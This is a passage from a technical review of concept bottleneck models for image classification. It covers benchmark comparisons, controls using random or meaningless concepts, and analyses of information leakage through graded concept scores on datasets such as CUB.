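De Santis and colleagues compared M-CBM with three earlier methods: the label-free CBM of Oikarinen and colleagues, DN-CBM, which is the method of *Discover-then-Name*, and VLG-CBM. In VLG-CBM a language model writes the list of concepts, and an object detector marks which pictures show each one. De Santis and colleagues changed VLG-CBM so that the detector checked every picture for every concept. In the original, it looked for a concept only in pictures of the classes assigned to that concept, which let the concept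 act as a disguised class label. These are the accuracies at an NCC of 5:

| Model | Source of concepts | CUB | ISIC2018 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black box | None | 76.67% | 79.37% | 76.15% |
| M-CBM | Learned from the black box | 73.70% | 72.75% | 72.18% |
| VLG-CBM, modified | Language model | 69.12% | 64.55% | Too costly to run |
| Label-free CBM | Language model | 58.08% | 61.44% | 62.20% |
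| DN-CBM, larger CLIP | Learned from CLIP | 48.12% | 43.92% | 60.23% |
| DN-CBM, smaller CLIP | Learned from CLIP | 38.21% | 35.38% | 46.71% |

M-CBM is more accurate than the best earlier method by 4.6 points on CUB, 8.2 on ISIC2018 and 10.0 on ImageNet. Its lead shrinks to 1.9, 2.9 and 3.7 points when De Santis and colleagues average accuracy over six NCC levels from 5 to 30, which include longer explanations. M-CBM's concepts seem to help most when a prediction can use only a few of them.

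M-CBM beat models that use concepts listed by language models or taken from CLIP, but the table includes no models that use human-defined concepts. The black-box models allow an indirect comparison with them. On CUB, M-CBM was 3.0 points less accurate than its black box, and Koh and colleagues' best CBM was 2.4 points less accurate than theirs. Koh and colleagues had an easier task because they put no limit on how many of the 112 concepts a prediction could use. Even so, these figures don't show that M-CBM's concepts predict birds better than human-defined ones.

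DN-CBM's last place also makes it hard to generalize about learned concepts, which don't necessarily suit the task. Its concepts come from an SAE, as M-CBM's do, but on CUB its larger version scores 26 points below M-CBM and 21 below VLG-CBM, whose concept list comes from a language model. The main reason is probably the SAE's training data. *Discover-then-Name* trained its SAE on CLIP's activations for a general collection of captioned web images, and intended the concepts to serve any task. M-CBM's SAE learned from a network already trained to distinguish CUB's 200 species.

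M-CBM's advantage also depends on which model names the concepts and marks the pictures. De Santis and colleagues repeated the experiment, replacing GPT-4.1 with the open-source model InternVL3.5 for both tasks and using an open-source tool to merge similar names. Accuracy at an NCC of 5 fell by 2.3 points on CUB and 5.4 on ISIC2018. On ImageNet it fell from 72.18% to 56.76%, below the label-free CBM and the larger DN-CBM. InternVL3.5 gave the same SAE features vaguer names, so more of them merged and only 1,768 concepts remained.

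The same problem affects the comparison with VLG-CBM, whose marks came from a detector that may be less capable than GPT-4.1. De Santis and colleagues measured how well each model predicted its own concepts on new pictures (50% is chance, 100% is perfect). On CUB, M-CBM scored 90% and VLG-CBM 62%, but M-CBM scored 74% with InternVL3.5 as the annotator. Part of the difference is therefore evidently due to the annotator, though M-CBM's concepts may also be easier for the network to detect because they came from the network, as De Santis and colleagues expected.

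### Other recent results

The gain is smaller when both methods use the same strong network. *Concepts from Representations* compares its SAE concepts with the language-model concepts of *Language in a Bottle* on 11 datasets, using the same version of CLIP for both. The learned concepts averaged 86.97% accuracy and the language-model concepts 85.72%. On CUB the figures were 84.80% and 81.90%. The lead exceeded two points on only three datasets, and there was no difference on one dataset of skin lesions. A linear predictor that used CLIP's activations without concepts averaged 87.38%, which left little room for one set of concepts to do much better than another. Some of the 1.25-point difference may come from the different ways the two methods calculate concept scores.

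*AnyBottle* (Stammer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model using a small set of learned concepts can match or nearly match the accuracy of a black-box model. The method starts with the features of an SAE and a black-box "teacher" that uses the same underlying network. In each round, it finds the images on which the concept model differs most from the teacher and adds the feature that best accounts for the difference. The resulting model was as accurate as the teacher on most of six image datasets and within two points on the others. On five of the six, it used 16 to 60 times fewer concepts than a linear predictor using all the active SAE features.

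The exception was skin lesions, where the method needed 135 concepts to reach 90% of its own final accuracy. DN-CBM also came closer to its teacher there, though with about ten times as many concepts. Stammer and colleagues also tested a version that picked SAE features at random. It ended with 231 concepts on average instead of 145, and was 2.1 points less accurate than the teacher instead of 0.4. Careful selection therefore made the set more than a third smaller but added only about 1.7 points of accuracy. As in M-CBM's results, none of the competing methods used human annotations.

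Black-box models are generally still more accurate than concept models that must be sparse. *Flexible Concept Bottleneck Model* (2025) holds the number of effective concepts (NEC) at about 30 for every concept model it tests, and the black-box model, which has no such limit, has the highest accuracy on all datasets. A version of the black-box model with sparse weights does poorly, so at least some of the black box's lead comes from being able to use all its features at once.

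### What a fair comparison must match

Researchers can attribute a gain to the concepts themselves only if the models they compare have the same number of concepts, scorer, underlying network (the backbone) and sparsity. The comparisons on CUB differ widely in how many of these they match.

| Comparison on CUB | Gain in points | Number | Scorer | Backbone | Sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yan and colleagues: workers' labels vs selected phrases | 17.8 | Same | Different | Different | Same |
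| Yan and colleagues: human-defined concepts vs selected phrases, both scored by CLIP | 12.6 | Same | Same | Same | Same |
| De Santis and colleagues: label-free CBM vs M-CBM | 15.6 | 208 vs 278 | Different | Same | Same |
| De Santis and colleagues: larger DN-CBM vs M-CBM | 25.6 | 4,096 vs 278 | Different | Different | Same |

The comparison that matches all four gives the smallest gain, 12.6 points, which is still substantial. It is probably the best evidence here that fitting concepts to the task improves accuracy. But the algorithm chose its phrases using the species labels, whereas nobody adapted the 312 human-defined concepts to CLIP or to these photographs. And since a phrase can describe several traits, two sets with the same number of concepts can differ in how much they describe.

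To match the scorer, researchers also have to match the labels it learned from. For M-CBM, a fair test would have GPT-4.1 label the same number of pictures for a human-defined list as for the SAE's concepts, then train the same layer on each set of labels. If two methods can't share a backbone, researchers can report how far each falls below a black-box model on its own backbone, as Stammer and colleagues do. This helps less when the black-box model performs poorly, as it did on their skin lesion data, because a method can come close to a poor model without being accurate.

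Comparisons can easily mismatch sparsity because the term has several meanings. NEC limits the weights in the label predictor, but a method can also limit how many concepts are active in each picture. *Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) adds this second limit to a label-free CBM as a control. On CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, the model was 39.7% accurate at an NEC of 5. Also limiting it to the five highest concept scores for each picture reduced accuracy to 25.0%, with the same concepts. But sparsity doesn't always reduce accuracy. Panousis and Marcos found that methods which learn which concepts to keep improved the accuracy of models built on CLIP-like networks. In their tests, greater sparsity also made the concepts that a model marked as present more likely to be correct, so models that differ in sparsity may also differ in faithfulness.

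Even a well-matched comparison on CUB can't show why a learned set did better, because nobody knows which concepts the human-defined list lacks. In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) found that 72 of 123 papers on concept models since 2020 used CUB, despite its noisy, missing and subjective labels. They built an artificial alternative, a set of 7,680 cartoon robots that a model sorts into "Glorps" and "Drents". Nine body parts define each robot. The researcher sets the rule that connects these parts to the label, and can treat foot shape, for example, as one concept or ten finer ones. A researcher could leave a relevant part out of the human-defined list, keep the pictures, network and scorer the same, and check whether a learned set gains accuracy by finding the missing part.

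## Can meaningless concepts give the same accuracy?

A gain in accuracy is evidence for a set of concepts only if meaningless concepts don't produce the same gain. Researchers can check this by replacing the concepts with nonsense, keeping the rest of the model the same and measuring accuracy again. In several well-known designs, meaningless concepts give about the same accuracy as real ones, at least when the model can use hundreds of them.

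### Random words

Yan and colleagues ran this control alongside their comparison of human-defined concepts with GPT-3 phrases. They made each nonsense concept by drawing one to five words at random from the whole English vocabulary. They then scored and classified the pictures in the same way as with the real phrases. These are the accuracies with 4 and with 512 concepts:

| Dataset | Random words, 4 | GPT-3 phrases, 4 | Random words, 512 | GPT-3 phrases, 512 |
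|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 2.42% | 12.98% | 64.79% | 67.64% |
| CIFAR-10 | 31.26% | 60.30% | 92.81% | 93.67% |
| CIFAR-100 | 10.17% | 16.13% | 77.40% | 77.55% |
| Stanford Cars | 5.06% | 13.41% | 75.09% | 75.13% |
| ImageNet animals | 3.78% | 8.81% | 75.12% | 75.75% |

With four concepts, the GPT-3 phrases are between 5 and 29 percentage points more accurate than the random words. With 512, they lead by 2.9 points on CUB and by less than one point on the other four datasets. Yan and colleagues also tested sizes in between on CUB. Cutting the random words from 512 to 256 reduced accuracy only slightly, but at 64 they were much less accurate than the GPT-3 phrases.

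Yan and colleagues also tested a second kind of nonsense that helps to explain the pattern. They combined one to three random colours with the word "wings", as in "red wings" and "yellow wings". With few concepts, these phrases did better than random words, perhaps because they at least describe birds. With many, they did worse because CLIP gives similar phrases similar scores, so each new phrase adds little information.

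CUB's human-defined concepts may have the same weakness, because many of them differ only in a colour word. With CLIP as the scorer, all 312 of them gave an accuracy 12 points lower than 512 random words did. Halving the number of random words made little difference, so 312 random words would probably also have beaten the human-defined concepts. If so, most of the 12.6-point lead that 312 selected phrases had over the human-defined concepts could have arisen without the phrases being more meaningful.

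Roth, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Waffling around for Performance*, tested meaningless text with CLIP, a model that can classify pictures without any training on the task. CLIP compares the picture with a short text for each class, such as "A photo of a waffle", and picks the class whose text matches best. Earlier work had improved accuracy by adding several GPT-3 descriptions to the class name, such as "which has a round shape", and averaging the matches. Roth and colleagues replaced the descriptions with random words or characters, such as "foot loud". Average accuracy over eight datasets was 57.34% for plain CLIP, 58.56% with the GPT-3 descriptions and 58.57% with the random text.

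Every text still contained the class name, so the random words didn't have to identify the class. Roth and colleagues think most of the improvement came from averaging over many versions of the text. Accuracy fell when they used only the best-matching GPT-3 description instead of the average. Meaning did help when it resolved an ambiguity, such as whether a "boxer" is a dog or an athlete. Adding a general category such as "food" or "bird" to the texts with random descriptions raised their average accuracy to 59.47%.

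### Why enough random concepts lose nothing

Yan and colleagues suspected that random phrases have nearly perpendicular CLIP vectors, so that their scores together preserve the information in the image. Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024) proved a related result in *VLG-CBM* for concepts that are random numbers rather than random words.

Suppose a network represents each picture by a vector z of d numbers, and a black-box classifier computes the score for a class as a weighted sum, f(z) = wᵀz + b, where w holds the weights and b is a constant. Now insert a layer of k concepts whose scores are Wz. W is a table of k rows and d columns, and every entry is an independent draw from a standard normal distribution, so the layer involves no words, labels or training. A new linear predictor then tries to reproduce f(z) from the k scores alone. Let E(k) be the squared difference between the two, averaged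 over pictures and over random draws of W, when the new predictor has the best possible weights. The theorem is:

E(k) ≤ λmax · (1 − k/d) · ‖w‖² if k < d

E(k) = 0 if k ≥ d

Here ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights, and λmax is the largest eigenvalue of z's variance matrix, or the variance of z in the direction where it varies most. The original network fixes both, so the number of concepts affects the bound only through 1 − k/d.

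The proof uses the fact that a weighted sum of the concept scores is also a weighted sum of the original d numbers. The new predictor can therefore copy f exactly if some combination of the k rows of W equals w. The rows point in random directions, so they span a random k-dimensional subspace of the d-dimensional space. Since no direction is favored, this subspace captures k/d of the squared length of w on average and misses the remaining 1 − k/d. The missing part causes a squared error of at most λmax times its squared length. Once k reaches d, the rows span the whole space with probability 1, so nothing is missing. Similarly, any two directions that aren't parallel can describe every position on a map, even if they aren't north and east.

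In Yan and colleagues' experiments d is 512, which gives these bounds:

| Random concepts, k | 1 − k/d | Bound on the error |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.875 | 87.5% of λmax‖w‖² |
| 256 | 0.5 | 50% of λmax‖w‖² |
| 512 | 0 | 0 |

This fits their results at 64 and 512. At 256, the bound still allows a large error, but their random words lost little accuracy. The actual error can be much smaller than the bound, which assumes that z varies equally in every direction. If most of the variation lies in a few directions, fewer concepts may be enough. Some error can also leave accuracy unchanged, because a prediction is correct as long as the right class has the highest score.

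The final step of the proof also applies to meaningful concepts. Any 512 concepts whose scores are independent linear functions of z preserve all the information in z, even if a birdwatcher would find every concept clear. A linear predictor using those 512 graded scores can therefore be as accurate as a linear classifier on z, whatever the concepts mean.

### Concepts that stand in for classes

Even very few meaningless concepts can give high accuracy if their annotations reveal the class. This can happen in the original VLG-CBM, which runs its detector for each concept only on pictures of the species it is listed for and labels all other pictures as lacking the concept. Suppose the list for the Savannah sparrow contains the meaningless phrase "bird pizza", and the detector marks it in most photographs of Savannah sparrows. The training labels for "bird pizza" are then almost the same as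 those for the species, so a network that learns to predict "bird pizza" has almost learned to recognize Savannah sparrows.

De Santis and colleagues tested this by replacing every concept name with "bird" and a random dictionary word. They included "bird" to make the detector more likely to mark the phrase in at least some pictures. With these names, VLG-CBM came close to black-box accuracy on CUB and did at least as well as with the real names. Its NCC was about 1.5, which means that one or two nonsense concepts accounted for 95% of a typical class score.

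Srivastava and colleagues included a control, but it did not detect this problem. They compared VLG-CBM with an untrained random layer, allowing each model an average of five concepts per class. VLG-CBM was 75.79% accurate on CUB and the random layer 68.91%, so meaningful concepts seemed to add 6.9 points. But the random layer had no annotation step, which is the step that gave VLG-CBM the class labels. A fair control has to put meaningless concepts through the same procedure as the real ones.

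When De Santis and colleagues made the detector check every picture for every concept, accuracy dropped substantially for both real and random names. The real names then gave slightly higher accuracy, but only at low NCC. They ran the same test on their own method, M-CBM, by substituting random phrases before GPT-4.1 marked the pictures. M-CBM's real concepts were more accurate than the random phrases at an NCC of 3 to 5 and about equally accurate at 10 or more.

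The models that marked the phrases may have applied them with some consistency. GPT-4.1, for example, might consistently choose round or yellow birds as showing "bird pizza", and the concept layer would then learn a real visual pattern. But the name still wouldn't help a reader understand the prediction.

### Shuffled labels

Another control keeps the concept names but breaks the link between the labels and the pictures. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (Park, 2026) shuffled the concept labels of the CIFAR-100 training pictures, so that each picture received the labels of another, and then retrained several models. Each concept was as common as before, and the same concepts still tended to occur together, but the labels no longer contained any information about the pictures. A model that relies on the concept labels should then do no better than chance, which is 1%.

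The label-free CBM was 65.3% accurate with shuffled labels and 64.8% with the right ones. Shuffling the labels reduced the accuracy of a "hard" CBM, which passes only a yes or no for each concept to the label predictor, from 62.0% to 1.0%. The label-free CBM passes on graded scores for up to 892 concepts, so it can probably preserve the network's information as the theorem describes, however badly it learns the concepts. A hard CBM can't preserve information this way. When the labels are shuffled, its encoder can't learn to tell pictures apart, and it presumably gives nearly every picture the same list of concepts.

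The label-free CBM was 2.8 points more accurate than the hard CBM, but only the hard CBM depended on correct concept labels. The intervention results are consistent with this. When Park set 50 randomly chosen concepts to their reference values, the hard CBM improved from 62.0% to 64.0%, while the label-free CBM declined from 64.8% to 61.2%. However, the label-free method normally includes a filter that discards concepts the network fails to learn, which Park had to switch off because it would have removed every shuffled concept.

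Shuffling can't detect concepts that stand in for classes. If someone trained a hard CBM on VLG-CBM's labels for "bird pizza", the labels would match the pictures closely. The model would be accurate before shuffling and its accuracy would fall to chance afterwards, just as it would for a model with good concepts.

A more direct check is to compare the concept scores with human annotations. In *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) did this for *Language in a Bottle*, the label-free CBM and VLG-CBM on three datasets. They gave all three methods the list of concepts that human annotators had used, so any faults would come from the scoring rather than the list. They measured how well each score agreed with the human labels and whether it mixed several concepts. They also checked whether, for the concepts least related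 to the class, the model's scores predicted the class better than the human labels did. That would mean the scores contained extra information about the class.

Debole and colleagues found that in many cases models predicted the right class from low-quality concepts, and that accuracy was not strongly correlated with concept quality. They describe a model that wrongly detects a necktie and uses it to decide that a celebrity is male, a prediction that may be correct even though the explanation is false. They left out DN-CBM because it can't work from a predefined list of concepts, so their results concern human-defined concepts with machine-made labels, and learned concepts might behave differently.

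### How much of the gain remains

Limiting the number of concepts makes these controls more informative. To rebuild w from random directions, a predictor generally has to combine a large share of them, which it can't do with only five concepts per class. At that limit (an NEC of 5), with a CLIP backbone, Srivastava and colleagues' random layer was 25.37% accurate on CUB, while VLG-CBM reached 60.38%.

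Without a limit on the number of concepts, a model's predictions can depend on many concepts with small weights. Srivastava and colleagues took models trained without such a limit and kept only the five largest weights for each bird species. This changed 49% of the label-free CBM's predictions and 81% of those from *Language in a Bottle*, so the top five concepts would have explained many of these predictions poorly.

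An NEC limit can also penalise a model for how it uses its concepts. Yan and colleagues' method gives every concept a weight for every class, so it can meet a limit of 5 only by having five concepts in total. Srivastava and colleagues measured its accuracy on CUB at 3.63%, far below the random layer's, which could use a different five of its 512 concepts for each species.

The limit is much less effective when the backbone has already learned the task. With a network trained on CUB's 200 species, the random layer was 68.91% accurate at an NEC of 5. Every random score mixes activations that already separate the species, and the predictor can pick the few most useful scores for each species. De Santis and colleagues used the same kinds of network as Srivastava and colleagues for CUB and ImageNet, so we can roughly compare M-CBM with Srivastava and colleagues' results for the random layer and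 the label-free CBM. The averages cover six NEC levels from 5 to 30.

| Model | CUB, NEC of 5 | CUB, average | ImageNet, NEC of 5 | ImageNet, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained random layer | 68.91% | 73.44% | 41.49% | 61.97% |
| Label-free CBM | 53.51% | 69.11% | 60.30% | 67.92% |
| M-CBM | 72.54% | 73.70% | 71.23% | 73.00% |

On CUB at an NEC of 5, M-CBM is 19.0 points more accurate than the label-free CBM but only 3.6 points more accurate than the random layer. Averaged over the six NEC levels, its lead over the random layer is 0.3 points. Most of its advantage over the label-free CBM on CUB is therefore not evidence that its concepts are more meaningful, because the random layer has most of that advantage too. On ImageNet, M-CBM leads the random layer by 29.7 points at an NEC of 5 and by 11.0 points on average, so the random layer accounts for much less of its accuracy there.

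These remainders are probably upper limits on what we can credit to meaning. The random layer is untrained, while M-CBM's concepts started as features that a sparse autoencoder fitted to the network. Fitted features could beat random directions even if nobody could say what they represented, as the sums of bird traits would in the eight-species example. De Santis and colleagues acknowledge that limiting the NCC does not eliminate leakage, because their models with random words were still far more accurate than chance.

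A small remainder doesn't show that the concepts are unclear, either. An expert could write several hundred precise, recognisable concepts for CUB, and a model that scored them all correctly might still predict no better than one that used random scores.

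## Does the extra accuracy come from what the concepts say?

An untrained random layer can preserve a network's information because it passes on many graded numbers. Trained concept scores are also graded. Most CBMs give the label predictor a score such as 0.83 for "striped chest" instead of a yes or no, and the exact value can help identify the species for reasons unrelated to stripes. This effect, called leakage, can make clearly named concepts predict much better than the named properties would allow.

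### What a score of 0.83 can carry

Suppose two equally common species both always have striped chests, so knowing that a bird has a striped chest doesn't help tell them apart. If the concept encoder scores the first species 0.83 and the second 0.91, a label predictor that splits the scores at 0.87 would still classify every bird correctly. But both scores mean "yes", so a person would read the same explanation for both birds.

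Espinosa Zarlenga defines leakage with mutual information, which measures in bits how much one quantity reveals about another. If C is the true value of a concept, Ĉ the model's score or other representation of it, and Y the label, there is leakage when

I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y)

In the example, the left-hand side is 1 bit and the right-hand side is 0 bits. Leakage can also occur between concepts, when the score for one concept contains more information about a second concept than the first concept's true value does.

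The definition of leakage requires the concept to have a true value, C. A learned concept has no true value until someone names it and decides which pictures fit the name, so we can measure its leakage only relative to that name.

In *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez describe how joint training can produce leakage. For example, cats and dogs both have fur and tails, but an encoder can score "fur" slightly higher for cats and "tail" slightly higher for dogs. This adds very little to the concept error and greatly reduces the label error. Havasi and colleagues trained joint CBMs on CUB with different weights on the concept error. Lowering the weight from 0.1 to 0.01 reduced species accuracy only from 82.7% to 82.1%, but the share of pictures in which the model got all 112 concepts right fell from 47.9% to 0.1%.

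Leakage doesn't require joint training. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained an encoder to score handwritten digits for "is a 4" and "is a 5". They then trained a separate label predictor to decide from the two scores whether a digit was odd or even. They had removed every 4 and 5 from the data, so the true value of both concepts was always "no". Those values alone should give only 50% accuracy, but the label predictor reached 69% using the encoder's scores.

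Their explanation is that a concept score depends on how far a picture lies from the boundary between "yes" and "no", as well as which side it is on. The "is a 4" scores had a correlation of −0.72 with position along the direction in which the digits varied most, and that position alone could separate odd from even digits with 86% accuracy.

Yes-or-no values carry less, but they can carry something. Mahinpei and colleagues drew random boundaries through the space of pictures and treated the side on which a digit fell as a concept. These are the accuracies for telling odd from even among the digits 0, 1, 6 and 7:

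| Random concepts | Yes-or-no values | Graded scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

In a simpler case, yes-or-no scores were enough to remove the problem. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) used artificial data in which the concepts were unrelated to the label. Graded scores still gave high accuracy, but rounding them to yes or no reduced it to about 50%.

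Missing concepts make leakage worse. In another experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues, the label is "yes" if at least two of three independent concepts are present, and each is present half the time. Knowing only two of them allows at most 75% accuracy, because when those two disagree, the answer depends on the third. Yet a joint CBM with only two concepts was more than 90% accurate, unless its training put a high weight on the concepts. Each of its two scores also carried information about the missing concept. Adding an unlabelled unit to absorb this information didn't help, because it didn't reliably pick up the missing concept.

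*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar effect on the knee x-rays in models trained with one clinical concept at a time. Predictors given the concept's true value had a typical error of 0.59 to 0.80 of a grade, depending on the concept. Independently trained CBMs did about as well, at 0.58 to 0.79. Joint CBMs had errors of only 0.44 to 0.50, also using a single concept score. A joint CBM with all ten concepts had an error of 0.42, so the other nine added little. Most of the joint models' advantage over the predictors given true values can't have come from the concept's clinical meaning.

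### Concept embedding models

A single score has limited room for extra information. Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, proposed a design with much more. A concept embedding model (CEM) computes two vectors from the picture for every concept, c⁺ for when the concept is present and c⁻ for when it is absent. It also computes a score p between 0 and 1, which mixes the two:

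ĉ = p · c⁺ + (1 − p) · c⁻

The label predictor receives a mixed vector of 16 numbers for each of the 112 concepts, or 1,792 numbers in total, but the explanation shows only the 112 scores. Two birds can both score 1 for "striped chest" and still have different vectors, because c⁺ depends on the whole image. Rounding the scores would therefore not stop the leakage, and neither would an intervention, which sets p to 1 or 0 but leaves c⁺ and c⁻ unchanged.

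Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues designed CEMs for tasks with incomplete concept sets. In their tests on five datasets, CEMs were about as accurate as networks without concepts, or more accurate. On one artificial task, they beat CBMs that give each concept a single score by up to 45 percentage points. During training, the method sets a random quarter of the concepts to their true values, which teaches the label predictor to respond to corrections. CEMs became more accurate when given correct concept values.

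The evidence that the vectors are interpretable is weaker. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues grouped pictures with similar vectors for a concept and checked whether the pictures in each group had the same true value for that concept. CEMs did at least as well on this test as ordinary CBMs. But the test can't detect leakage. If the vectors for "white wings" sorted the birds by species, each group would contain only birds with white wings or only birds without them, and the result would be perfect. Something like this happened in their experiments. Among birds with white wings, those of the same species tended to have similar vectors. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues regard this as additional meaning that the vectors have captured, but by the definition above it is leakage, because having white wings doesn't distinguish one white-winged species from another.

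They also trained a CEM on a quarter of CUB's concepts and predicted the remaining three quarters from its vectors with 94.3% accuracy, compared with 91.8% for a CBM with extra unlabelled units. Some of this accuracy is possible without leakage, since many bird traits occur together. But a vector that helps predict traits it isn't named after is harder to interpret as representing one trait, even though it is more useful to the label predictor.

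### What happens when training removes the leakage

One way to find out how much accuracy depends on leakage is to penalise it. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, point out that CBM training requires each score to contain its concept but doesn't require it to contain nothing else. Their minimal CBM adds the missing requirement:

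I(Ĉ; X | C) ≈ 0

The score should contain no information about the picture X beyond whether the concept is present. For a yes-or-no concept, the penalty pulls the score towards 3 when the concept is present and towards −3 when it is absent, and training adds random noise to the score. The noise then mostly hides small differences like the one between 0.83 and 0.91.

Almudévar and colleagues tested the method on five datasets, leaving some relevant information out of the concepts each time. These are the accuracies of a standard CBM and of a minimal CBM with the strongest penalty:

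| Dataset | Standard CBM | Minimal CBM |
|---|---|---|
| MPI3D (objects on a robot arm) | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| Shapes3D (simple shapes in a room) | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 (everyday objects and animals) | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| CUB | 77.6% | 73.5% |
| AwA2 (animals) | 91.1% | 88.7% |

On MPI3D and Shapes3D, the task is to identify an object's shape from concepts that describe other properties. All the models, with or without leakage, predicted those concepts with 100% accuracy. About 75 points of the standard CBM's accuracy on MPI3D therefore came from information that its concepts didn't describe.

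On CUB the loss was only 4.1 points, and with a medium penalty it was just 0.2. These losses may understate the leakage, because even the strongest penalty did not remove all of it. Almudévar and colleagues measured how much the scores reduced uncertainty about the omitted bird attributes, beyond the reduction possible from the true concepts. The extra reduction was 3.8% for the standard CBM and 2.4% for the minimal one. By the same measure, CEMs held more extra information than a black-box network on MPI3D and CIFAR-10, though less on Shapes3D.

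### Auditing the accuracy on CUB

Saralajew and colleagues investigated in more detail where the accuracy on CUB comes from. A classifier can reach 37.5% accuracy from the workers' labels for individual pictures. They treat this figure as a reference for how much the concepts can explain, not as a ceiling, because the labels are noisy and a model may legitimately use how broad or dark a stripe is when the worker could only mark it as present or absent. Majority-vote labels would be useless as a reference, because a lookup table could identify every bird from them.

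A model that exceeds 37.5% is therefore not necessarily leaking. To see how much of a model's accuracy its displayed scores can explain, Saralajew and colleagues froze each trained model and fitted a new linear classifier, called a probe, to the scores alone. They also fitted probes to the scores rounded to yes or no, and to the CEM's full vectors.

| Model and training labels | Model's own accuracy | Probe on scores | Probe on rounded scores | Probe on vectors |
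|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEM, majority vote | 76.9% | 69.7% | 69.5% | 75.0% |
| CEM, individual pictures | 67.5% | 52.2% | 38.8% | 68.6% |
| CBM, majority vote | 72.6% | 69.0% | 68.5% | – |
| CBM, individual pictures | 58.2% | 57.2% | 52.1% | – |

Predictions from the CEM's displayed scores are less accurate than the CEM's own predictions, by 7.2 points with majority-vote labels and 15.3 points with labels for individual pictures. The probe on the vectors recovers nearly all of the lost accuracy, so the missing information is in the vectors, which readers don't see. The gaps for the CBM are smaller, and may arise partly because its label predictor was trained together with the encoder and the probe was not.

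Rounding the CEM's scores reduces the accuracy they support to 38.8%, close to the reference, when the labels describe individual pictures. With majority-vote labels, rounding barely reduces accuracy, because the list of yes-or-no answers already identifies the species. A model can recognise the species first and then produce the matching list. Havasi and colleagues' best model passed only yes-or-no concepts to its label predictor and still identified 81.7% of the birds. That rules out leakage through small differences between scores, but it doesn't show that the model found each trait in the picture.

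To find out how species information gets into the scores, Saralajew and colleagues varied the encoder's design. One change was to replace a ResNet50 network, in which every score can depend on nearly the whole picture, with BagNets, which compute each score from a single small patch. The pictures were 224 pixels wide, and the labels came from the majority vote.

| Area available to each score | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy of a probe |
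|---|---|---|
| Nearly the whole picture | 95.8% | 72.1% |
| One patch 33 pixels wide | 90.4% | 42.8% |
| One patch 17 pixels wide | 84.0% | 32.0% |
| One patch 9 pixels wide | 76.2% | 15.9% |

With 33-pixel patches, predictions from the scores are about as accurate as predictions from the workers' labels. Not all of the 29-point drop to that level is due to leakage, though. A small patch can miss shapes and patterns that are part of what a concept means, and the two kinds of network differ in other ways, as Saralajew and colleagues acknowledge.

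Joint training had a clearer effect. With the same 33-pixel patches, it raised the probe's species accuracy from 43% to 55% but lowered concept accuracy from 90.4% to 70.6%. The ROC-AUC also fell, from 83% to 72%. It measures how well the scores rank pictures with a concept above pictures without it, and 50% is chance. The scores became better at predicting species but worse at measuring the concepts they were named after, the opposite of what we would expect from the argument from accuracy.

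Species information can also enter through the overall strength of a network's response. In a standard CBM, a longer feature vector raises many concept scores at once. When Saralajew and colleagues removed the effect of vector length from one such model, its species accuracy fell from 39.8% to 3.4%, but its concept accuracy fell only from 82.8% to 81.6%. Separate features for each concept gave better concept scores and higher species accuracy than one shared set, so sharing features, another suspected source, did not help.

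### Wings that the model reads from the head

A score based on a small patch may still come from the wrong part of the image. Margeloiu and colleagues noticed that maps for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird and maps for "leg color" missed the legs, but they thought their mapping methods might be unsuitable. BagNets avoid this problem because the patch behind each score is known exactly. Saralajew and colleagues measured how often that patch lay within about 34 pixels of the body part named in the concept.

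| Body part | Majority-vote labels | Labels for individual pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Head or bill | 80% | 59% |
| Body | 18% | 46% |
| Wing | 21% | 39% |
| Tail | 1% | 8% |
| Leg | 3% | 4% |

With majority-vote labels, which are the same for every picture of a species, the model mostly used the head to predict concepts about other parts of the bird. This works because the head is a good guide to the species, and the species determines the wing and belly labels. The model relied on this shortcut less with labels for individual pictures, but it still rarely located tails and legs.

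Saralajew and colleagues then blurred the named part and measured how far the concept score fell. In the model with 33-pixel patches, blurring the head lowered the scores for head concepts by 0.755, on a scale from −1 to 1. Blurring any other part lowered the scores for that part's concepts by only 0.135.

Blurring the named part barely changed the CEM's scores. On a scale from 0 to 1, they fell by an average of 0.034, only 0.017 more than when the blur covered a random area. Yet blurring the named part changed the CEM's predicted species in 19.4% of cases. Someone comparing the explanations before and after would have seen almost no reason for the new prediction.

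This could also weaken interventions. If the score for "striped wing" depends on the head, the label predictor learns to use it as evidence about the head. When a person looks at the wing and corrects the score, the new score describes only the wing, but the predictor still uses it as evidence about the head. Saralajew and colleagues did not test corrections, so it is unclear how often this makes them less effective.

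These models all used human-defined concepts, which complicates the comparison with learned ones. If a learned set predicts better than CUB's 112 concepts, the accuracy it beats may already include a good deal from leakage. The learned set may also leak, and its accuracy doesn't measure how much.

### The case for allowing some leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that leakage is common but argues that it doesn't always make models worse. When a concept set is incomplete, leakage can supply the missing information, I(Y; X | C), and it is benign under two conditions. Espinosa Zarlenga states these conditions by dividing each concept's representation into a part that corrections change and a residual R that they don't change.

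The first condition is sufficiency, which means that the residuals contain the information the concepts lack:

I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C)

The second is localisation, which means that the part a correction changes carries the information that the concept itself gives about the label. In the earlier example, eight species differ in crown, bill and chest band, but the human-defined set includes only crown and bill. Leakage would be benign there if the residual carried the chest band and correcting "red crown" changed only the information about the crown.

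To encourage this, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the training objective: the label error after every concept has been set to its true value. If corrections change only the concept part and the label predictor is flexible enough, the lowest error it can reach is

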